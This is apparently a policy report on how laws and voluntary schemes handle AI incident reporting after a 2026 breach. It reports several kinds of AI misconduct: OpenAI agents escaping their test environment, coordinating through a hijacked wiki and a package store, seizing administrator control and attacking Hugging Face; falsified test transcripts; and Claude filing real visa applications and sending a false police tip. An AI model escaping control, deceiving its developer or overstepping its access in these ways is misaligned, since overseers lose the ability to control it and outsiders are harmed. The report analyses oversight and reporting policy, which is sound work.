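The officials' best argument rests on the last requirement, that faking test records must have made a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion materially more likely. Hundreds of agents organising an attack on another company is some evidence of this, but SB 53 gives no method for measuring the increase. The officials' conclusion was therefore defensible on the facts known in early August. On 26 August, METR published its evidence about the falsified transcripts, which could reasonably have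 led both OpenAI and the state to reconsider the fourth clause.

While SB 53 was going through, the legislature had narrowed the definition by limiting "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is sensible, since a state office with a few specialists could do little with thousands of routine security alerts. But it doesn't justify making the same escape reportable only if somebody gets hurt.

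The exemption probably made little difference to what the public learned about the breach itself. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, a day after establishing it, and SB 53 would have allowed 15 days. The lack of a duty to report mattered more in May and June, when OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet and had begun to take over internal systems. If the law had required companies to report near misses, an outside authority could have learned about this before the attack on Hugging Face.

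California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the breach. The investigation does not depend on a report under SB 53. OpenAI has since called for the law to be stronger. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### New York's shorter deadline and borrowed definition

The RAISE Act would not have closed this gap. Its original text covered models that acted without a user's request, models that escaped and the loss of human control. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a spokesman for the bill's Senate author said this wording could include events that had not yet led to harm. The final version adopted California's definition. From January 2027, developers will have to tell New York about an incident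 within 72 hours, but a breach like the one at Hugging Face will raise the same doubts as in California.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that a law based on the computing power used in training misses much of the risk from agents, which also depends on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is used. Developers of freely downloadable models may never see what goes wrong with them, so Matias and Zhang want companies throughout the supply chain to report incidents. This would bring in many companies with little experience of investigating AI. Matias and Zhang also point out that there are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, which would make the reports hard to compare.

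### The breach under EU rules

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI. It is less clear that the AI Act required OpenAI to do so.

The Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm, and on that definition alone OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The breach caused no death or serious harm to anyone's health. It did not seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, since Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. It may have violated fundamental rights if the agents obtained personal data unlawfully. It is debatable whether replacing stolen credentials and securing 41 servers amounts to "serious harm to property".

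The code of practice provides a firmer basis for requiring a report. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and specifically mentions cyberattacks. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description well. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

However, the Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before its release. The main model in the attack was an unreleased prototype, but some of the agents ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. OpenAI may have had a duty to notify, or it may have done so as a precaution. Article 73 does not apply, because the agents were not a high-risk system of the kind it covers.

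The EU rules therefore come closer than California's to covering a breach like this one, but GovAI notes that they do not require an independent external investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The AI Office may learn in detail how OpenAI's agents escaped without that information reaching a rival whose test environment has the same weakness.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US Congress would make many more escapes reportable. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Even if no harm followed, developers would have to report unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and any case where a model deceived its developer outside a test for deception. They would have 72 hours to tell a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

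The breach at Hugging Face would almost certainly count as a loss of control under the bill. The June compromise of OpenAI's package store might also count, although companies could dispute this because the bill does not define the term. The bill would require almost as little detail in a report as California does. It would give the government earlier warnings of incidents, but the under secretary could not subpoena documents or witnesses to find out what caused them.

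The bill would also override the state rules on incident reporting, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Companies would file a single federal report instead of several overlapping ones, but there would be no state rules to fall back on if the federal scheme worked badly or a future administration neglected it. Like Markey's bill, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

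### Federal guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten key practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. The three agencies call AI "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

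The fullest legal summary, the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, gives the two main definitions. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. A control near miss is not itself a control incident but creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

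Neither definition requires harm to an outsider. Under the first, OpenAI would have had a control incident by 5 July at the latest, when it found that agents had taken administrator control of its package store. A near miss might occur when an agent finds a way out of its test environment but runs out of time to use it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes another likely control incident. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

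"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If someone hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies do not treat the agent as the primary cause. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ, but it can be hard to apply at the start, since a company may need a full investigation to find out whether an agent obeyed a hidden command. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga also criticises the exclusion as a blind spot for organisations that agents may harm, although his company sells security services to such organisations.

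The advice on evidence addresses several problems METR encountered at OpenAI. Companies should preserve the model's weights, earlier saved versions, the test environment and network logs, as far as an investigation needs them. They should also keep records of actions that their controls blocked, which are often the best evidence of a near miss. Logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and inaccessible to agents. People should verify the key facts, and a model from another family should cross-check the analysis. METR, by contrast, relied on a model that had taken part in the attack.

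Organisations need to preserve the model and its environment because an AI system may behave differently each time it runs. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that this makes incidents difficult to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators can use a log to see what an agent did, but they need the model itself to test what it would have done with a different instruction.

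Hoefer notes that the agencies also want a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. England's health service has moved away from root cause analysis, and AI companies could learn little from an analysis that traced an escape to one faulty network setting and stopped there. That is less likely if they follow the advice to look for similar failures in other agents and to replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should allow testing to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. At OpenAI on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

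All this is voluntary. The agencies ask companies to meet their existing legal duties first, and then to share information on control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review nevertheless expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That would put some pressure on companies to follow them, and would also give companies a reason to be careful about what they write down. The lawyers also advise companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, to keep the results confidential.

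NIST may extend its general incident-response guide to cover misuse and malfunction of AI as well as cyberattacks, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The White House's stated demands go further. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for telling federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. According to Hoefer, the government was still building this system in early November. It is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't disclose an incident, because Congress has passed no general AI law that would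 back up the demand.

### Who should receive the reports

Michael's process will have to specify who receives the reports and whether they can also punish the company that sends them. Wei and Heim reviewed American reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They describe the design of such systems along seven dimensions, which the table applies to SB 53.

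| Dimension | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly to alert the government; also accountability |
| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, outside groups, governments | Developers and the public report to the emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and security where someone tampers with weights |
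| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Harm, except in the deception clause |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier models, voluntary for others |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, since public-records law does not apply |
| Action after a report | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Review, possible sharing, and a yearly summary |

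The first two dimensions largely determine whether people will speak openly. Wei and Heim give the example of a voluntary system in which companies report their own failures directly to a regulator. The reports are meant to help everyone learn, but companies won't send them if they fear a fine. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that AI may need separate systems for learning and for accountability.

In New York, the office that will receive incident reports will also enforce parts of the law against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The EU's AI Office has a similar double role. California formally separates the two roles, with the emergency office receiving reports and the attorney general seeking penalties of up to $1 million. But SB 53 also lets the attorney general pass incident reports to other authorities, so a company cannot assume that its report will stay with the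 emergency office. The NIST and NSA centres in the federal guidance do not regulate AI companies, but the guidance cannot give a company any legal protection for what it tells them.

Giving reports to an enforcer is less of a problem when the harm is serious. The victims usually know that something has happened, and a company that hides its part risks a heavier penalty later, as happened to Cruise. But sometimes only the team that saw a near miss knows about it, and threatening the team's employer with a fine is a poor way to find out. Lawmakers could reasonably send compulsory reports of harm to a regulator and reports of near misses to a body with no power to punish, much as American aviation does with NASA's reporting scheme for close calls.

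Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of source. One study they cite estimated that existing systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the main database and added information to another 7 per cent, which others had also reported. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of worker. For AI, this would mean giving victims a proper way to report. SB 53 allows members of the public to report, but it requires the office to review only developers' reports, so Hugging Face could not have counted on a review if it had reported the attack itself.

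Their study identifies common designs and explains the reasons for them, but it does not measure which designs reduce accidents. What counts as a failure is also much clearer in the industries it covers than in AI development.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief turns the lessons of the summer into seven proposals for American states and the EU:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
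2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. (Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after shutting them out.)
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which would reduce the legal exposure of companies that report early and candidly.
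7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

A month later, NIST, the NSA and CISA adopted versions of the first, second and fifth proposals, but only as voluntary practices. The seventh proposal resembles what Peerally and colleagues suggested for English health care. The third and sixth are more contentious.

### Compulsory independent investigation

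METR agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that METR did a good job but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". Only an investigator with a legal right to ask about the safeguards and the response could have insisted on an answer.

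One objection to requiring inquiries by law is the amount of work involved. In the TechRadar article, the Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. METR's inquiry at OpenAI took three people about four weeks. Thirty such inquiries would take 90 person-months, or more than 20 people working full time over those four months. A national body could manage this, but METR could not. Most of the 30 probably do not deserve an inquiry on that scale, so a law would need a threshold. Someone other than the company should apply it, because a company may classify its own serious incidents as minor.

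Finding the investigators would also be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed requirement for tests before release would bind only as far as the responsible agency can keep up. It suggests that, with roughly five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The same applies to investigations. A handful of large companies would give a small public team enough work to develop expertise, and the team would not depend on those companies to invite it back.

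Companies can also argue that an investigation would expose trade secrets and security flaws. A detailed account of an escape could indeed help attackers, and the investigators' own computers would become a target. But these risks better justify controlling what is published than refusing investigators access. SB 53 already has a workable rule for publication. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish, but must generally describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. An investigation law could adopt this rule but let the investigator, not the company, decide what to remove.

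The objection about liability is harder to answer, because a thorough inquiry records what engineers knew and when, and injured parties will want to use that record in court. The NTSB's arrangement, which keeps the board's own reports out of civil suits but allows its staff's factual reports to be used, is a reasonable compromise. Adopting it would not remove the risk of prosecution, and some employees would still refuse to talk. But voluntary inquiries have the same problem, and companies can limit them further by conducting them through their lawyers.

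The case for a compulsory investigation is strong for a breach as serious as the one at Hugging Face, because an outside company suffered the damage and the main unanswered questions concern decisions by OpenAI's own staff. The case is weaker for near misses, because a legal investigation of every serious one would discourage companies from recording them. A law might therefore do better to begin with incidents that affect outsiders.

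### Safe harbour for developers

A company that finds a near miss in its own records has a strong reason to keep quiet. Hoefer observes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

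The main argument against shielding companies from liability when they report incidents is that liability gives them a reason to prevent incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms as the backstop for a developer's other duties, with no blanket safe harbour. If prompt reporting removed the consequences of an incident, a company could take more risks, knowing it would only have to file a report.

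The strength of this objection depends on what the protection covers. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's booking system and causes $3 million of damage, and its developer reports this within two days. A narrow safe harbour would prevent the hospital from using the report itself as evidence, but the hospital could still sue using its own logs and records it obtained through the court. A broader one would also spare the developer a fine from the regulator. The broadest would block the hospital's claim, leaving the hospital to pay for damage caused by the developer's agent.

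The criticism applies fully only to the broadest version. The narrow version leaves the hospital with everything it would have had without the report, and seems a reasonable exchange for information that might protect other hospitals. Relief from fines is harder to judge. It could make sense for a near miss or a first minor incident, but not for a company that ignored earlier warnings or, like Cruise, left the worst part out of its report.

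The benefit of even a well-designed safe harbour is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents this summer without one, but OpenAI did so after Hugging Face had published its account of the breach, and Anthropic started looking for its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. Neither case shows what a company does with a near miss that no outsider has noticed. GovAI's suggested pilot is therefore sensible, provided that it starts with near misses, where there is no victim whose claim it could weaken. The pilot would succeed if companies began to report events that nobody else could have discovered, with enough detail for another developer to check its own systems.

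## Confidential near-miss reporting: NASA's aviation system and the SAFE proposal

American aviation has given people limited protection for reporting near misses since the 1970s. Pilots and others who report their own mistakes to NASA can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. NASA received about 106,000 reports in 2023. In August 2026, a coalition of technology companies cited this scheme as a model for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report failures of their AI agents. SAFE would keep those reports confidential, but it could not protect anyone from a penalty or a lawsuit.

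### Why pilots report to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descending towards Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a ridge in Virginia. The crew told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting programme in May 1975. It asked pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in April 1976 NASA, which understood aviation but could not punish anyone, took over receiving the reports. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and decides on penalties, but NASA runs it largely outside the FAA's influence, according to AVweb's *ASRS*. The FAA therefore never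 learns who sent a report.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to each report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, dispatcher, cabin crew member or drone operator describes the event online or on paper. The top strip of the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts, who are themselves experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days and decide how much attention it needs. If it describes a continuing hazard, they can send out an alert with the identifying details removed.
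3. The analysts group reports about the same event and select some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter and returns the strip as proof that the person filed a report.
5. After a final check, the coded report goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original.

The reports are confidential but not anonymous, because NASA knows who filed them until its analysts have finished asking questions. The same arrangement would solve the problem of following up on anonymous reports under Markey's bill.

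NASA promises not to provide reports for disciplinary action, and the FAA promises not to use them for that purpose. The FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for people who have reported a breach of its rules, on four conditions. The breach must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the person was unfit for the job. The FAA must not have found the person in breach of its rules in the previous five years. The person must have reported to NASA within ten days of the breach, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

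Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace on 1 June and reports it on 5 June. If the FAA traces her flight from radar records in July, it can still record a violation, but she can show the returned strip and keep her licence. If she had waited for the FAA to call, she would have had no protection. If she had hit another aircraft, the waiver would not have applied, no matter how quickly she reported it.

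Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once filed a confidential report to NASA. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, and he thought he could enter busy airspace that the controller had told him to stay out of. He writes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that he reported it because NASA had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome.

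### What analysts can do with the reports

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 alerts. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while they wait to land. The FAA confirmed that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for it and promised to correct them within weeks. Another alert led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted cross marking pavement closed to aircraft, because crews could miss it in bad weather.

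NASA's figures work out at about one alert for every 190 reports up to 2013, but only about one for every 600 from 2014 to 2023. Reports may have become more repetitive, or analysts may have less time to follow up each one. England's health service had a similar problem when it collected far more reports than its staff could investigate.

The number of reports cannot show how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to report. If reports about one runway double in a year, the runway may have become more dangerous, or traffic may have increased, or a union may have reminded its members to file. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The waiver also encourages people to report events in which they may have broken a rule. Even so, according to the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*,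 people often wrongly treat the data as statistically valid.

The reports are also hard to verify. Analysts usually have only one person's account, and once NASA has destroyed the original, nobody can go back to the reporter or match the account to a particular flight. So although ASRS is good at finding hazards, someone else has to establish how common they are and what causes them.

ASRS also has no authority to fix the problems it finds. It depends on the FAA, airports and airlines, which have the staff and routines to act on its alerts. An AI scheme would need organisations that can do the same, as well as a trusted place to send reports.

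### A proposed exchange for failures of AI agents

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. On 4 August the alliance published a draft of SAFE for comment. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face. By then the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

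SAFE would be open to AI developers, companies that use their models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would agree to report an AI system that gets into an outsider's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authority to do so. They would also report certain near misses.

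The duty to report an incident would not depend on the model's intentions. The draft states that a model's belief that it was in a simulation may explain an incident but does not remove this duty. Anthropic had explained Claude's break-ins this way five days before the draft appeared.

The draft sets a series of deadlines:

| When | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
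| Within 72 hours | Notify customers whose data may credibly have been exposed |
| Within four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| Within 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The 30-day report matters most to outsiders, but it is also the easiest to avoid. The draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes it "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company that expects a lawsuit can nearly always find a legal reason to delay it.

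Even with this exception, the deadline is ambitious by current standards. Manifold Security, an AI security company, examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. A reporting deadline would not shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

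Members would also keep detailed evidence, including prompts, logs, credentials and a record of each agent's actions. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists possible controls from the draft for agents that reach real systems by mistake, such as blocking internet access by default and stopping an agent automatically when it is unclear what it is allowed to do. Reviewers would also ask whether an outside partner had undermined a control the company relied on. This question applies to Anthropic's case, where a misunderstanding with a testing company had left the internet connection open.

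### How SAFE differs from the aviation system

| | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual aviation workers | Member organisations |
| What they report | Hazards and unsafe events; accidents get no protection | Breaches, leaks and certain near misses |
| Who runs it | NASA, a public body that cannot punish | A working group under the Linux Foundation, with a promise of independent governance |
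| Where the money comes from | The FAA | The Linux Foundation relies largely on technology companies |
| Protection from penalties | FAA waiver, with exceptions | None |
| What happens to the evidence | NASA destroys the original report | Members preserve detailed records |
| What the public can read | A searchable database and a monthly newsletter | Preliminary reports and recommendations, where SAFE and its members think it safe |
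| Role of the regulator | Pays, grants the waiver and receives alerts | Observer |
| Power to order changes | None | None |

SAFE's supporters have confused two parts of aviation safety. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's system, and compared an agent's harness, the software through which it receives information and acts, to a flight recorder. NASA's analysts work from people's written accounts, while crash investigators such as the NTSB use flight recorders, which they have legal powers to obtain. SAFE would ask companies for the kind of evidence crash investigators collect, but it would not have those powers or give companies the protection that people who report to NASA receive.

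The biggest obstacle to SAFE is probably the lack of legal protection. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a company newsletter, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a company had kept for SAFE. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback". The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats, but that information is usually about an outside attacker, while a SAFE report would often describe the company's own mistake.

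Copying the aviation waiver would not solve this problem. The FAA can waive its own fines, but an AI regulator could not waive Hugging Face's right to sue OpenAI, which only legislation could limit. The aviation waiver also excludes accidents, and most events that SAFE's members would have to report already have a victim. A similar waiver could protect companies that report near misses to SAFE, and SAFE would find those reports the hardest to get.

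AI companies also lack one of the reasons pilots have for reporting near misses. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores observed that controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not the pilot admits it, so limited immunity is valuable to pilots. An AI near miss may be visible only in the developer's logs. A developer that doesn't report it will probably face no penalty, so a waiver gives it little reason to report. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

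Removing names would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. One pilot among many thousands is hard to identify from an account of a missed radio call. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a report about hundreds of agents sharing messages through a package store would point to OpenAI even without names.

SAFE also differs from NASA's system because its members are mostly organisations, so a manager or lawyer could stop a report. Under a scheme like NASA's, which accepts reports from individuals, an engineer on the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May could have reported it herself.

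Accascina's main objection is that SAFE has no counterpart to NASA. He would let industry build SAFE quickly but involve public institutions from the start, for example in deciding how to classify incidents. He compares SAFE with the internet address system, which the United States handed to a private-sector body in 1998. By his account, governments and users elsewhere took nearly 20 years to accept its legitimacy. SAFE's categories would similarly shape what people later count as an AI incident.

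SAFE's recommendations could also serve the commercial interests of the companies drafting it. Several of them sell security products, and others sell the chips or software that agents run on. A recommendation to monitor agents in real time could be good advice and also increase a member's sales. SAFE would therefore need reviewers who have nothing to sell, and a public explanation of the evidence for each recommendation.

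### What has become of SAFE

On 2 September Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* says the move was meant to prevent a single company from steering the alliance. The handover reduces Nvidia's control, but an organisation that depends on many technology companies is still less independent of the industry than NASA is.

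That day the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a draft open for comment (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*). The alliance has continued to grow, and the software company GitLab joined in October (GitLab, *Building AI security in the open*, 2026). But nobody appears to have announced that SAFE has started taking reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the summer's best-known breaches, were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. In June an OpenAI agent had also got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. SAFE's rules would have required faster notice, but only if OpenAI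 had joined. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, admitted that the company should have acted sooner. He supported legal rules on reporting but did not commit OpenAI to a deadline.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The largest AI developers already have a confidential channel of their own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about serious risks. The first participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets out what they may share:

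- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve its tests, safeguards or plans for responding to incidents. These limits protect trade secrets and reduce the risk of breaking competition law, but they also leave out much of what a safety investigator would want to know. An agent's escape from a test could count as evidence of a dangerous capability, but a manager's decision to let the test continue does not fit any of the categories well.

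Only member companies see what the others share. The Forum hopes to add more developers and explore sharing some information with governments. It claims that the first year brought "concrete safety and security improvements" and helped produce practical resources on misuse, but it gives no figures or examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether a warning from one company has ever led another to fix something.

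The events of the summer cast some doubt on how well this channel works for near misses. OpenAI had warnings about its agents from May, but Anthropic, a party to the same agreement, began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. If OpenAI had shared its earlier warnings through the Forum, Anthropic might have found its own open internet connection sooner. OpenAI may have shared something and Anthropic missed its relevance, or OpenAI may not yet have understood the warnings well enough to pass them on.

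The Forum argues that voluntary reporting generally suits near misses better than compulsory reporting, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. It also says companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. Both concerns are reasonable, though the Forum's members are the companies a wider duty would apply to. A law could address the second concern by stating that sharing a near miss creates no new duty to report it, but that incidents the law already covers must still be reported.

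### Combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting

A confidential exchange can operate alongside other channels. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose three kinds of reporting under common national standards. Organisations would have to report certain incidents to an outside body, usually a government agency. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own accessible way to report. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents.

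The Hugging Face breach shows why several channels might help. OpenAI staff could have used the voluntary channel in May. Hugging Face could have reported the attack as a victim before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI would have had to report once it realised the agents were its own. A body that received all three reports could have compared them and might have connected the attack to OpenAI sooner.

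Dixon and Frase support compulsory reporting with figures from New York, where the state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected only 176 from the state over a similar period. But the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, which probably explains part of the gap. They also say New York's data led to new procedures in 2001, which helped reduce operations on the wrong patient or body part from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though a change that small could easily be chance.

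ASRS also shows that a voluntary system can attract a great many reports when people trust it and gain something by using it. The New York figures are evidence that regulators cannot rely on voluntary reporting to count serious harm, which ASRS does not try to do, but they do not show that voluntary reporting must fail.

Dixon and Frase describe an AI incident as an event in which someone suffers harm, so their scheme would need to cover near misses explicitly. The voluntary channel is the natural place for them, provided it keeps learning separate from accountability, as Wei and Heim suggest.

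### Who learns from a confidential report

Confidential sharing can leave the public worse informed than the companies. Accascina warns that people who build AI outside a closed network will keep making mistakes that its members already understand. A hospital that runs a freely available model may need to know that agents can use a package store to reach the internet, but it is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

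Some incident details could help attackers, and victims may not want publicity. OpenAI lets organisations affected by its agents decide whether to be named, and otherwise publishes a general account of what happened. Security and privacy concerns justify removing names and technical details, but they seldom justify withholding what kind of control failed.

NASA's aviation reporting system publishes the lessons from reports but keeps the reporters' identities secret. People outside NASA search its database more than 2,000 times a month, and readers viewed its newsletter about 740,000 times in 2023. The published lessons help other pilots avoid the same mistake, but they do little for a passenger who wants to know which airline made it. An AI exchange that copied this approach would give the public just as little information about who made a mistake, so it could not replace independent investigations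 or compulsory reporting of serious harm.

Accascina proposes that SAFE publish lessons by default and allow only narrow, temporary exceptions that others can review. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe. SAFE could also publish how many reports it received each year and how many of the resulting lessons it withheld, so outsiders would notice if most lessons stayed secret.

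## What databases, journalists, testers and affected organisations find

Confidential schemes depend on somebody deciding to report. Much of what the public knows about AI failures came out instead because a journalist wrote a story, a tester noticed odd network traffic or a website owner saw that the site was under attack. Two large databases collect such cases from the news. In 2026 volunteers, testers and affected organisations also uncovered a series of incidents with AI agents, but each could see only part of what had happened.

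### Two databases built on news reports

McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating mistakes that nobody had recorded in one place. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and editors review it before adding it to an incident's record. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. The database also accepts near misses, but those inside companies seldom become news.

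The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also links its entries to news articles, but AI writes the summaries and explains why each event counts as an incident, and the results can be unreliable. In September 2026 the monitor had at least three entries on OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki in spring 2026. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the takeover with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone counting entries would count the takeover three times, twice in the wrong year. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views.

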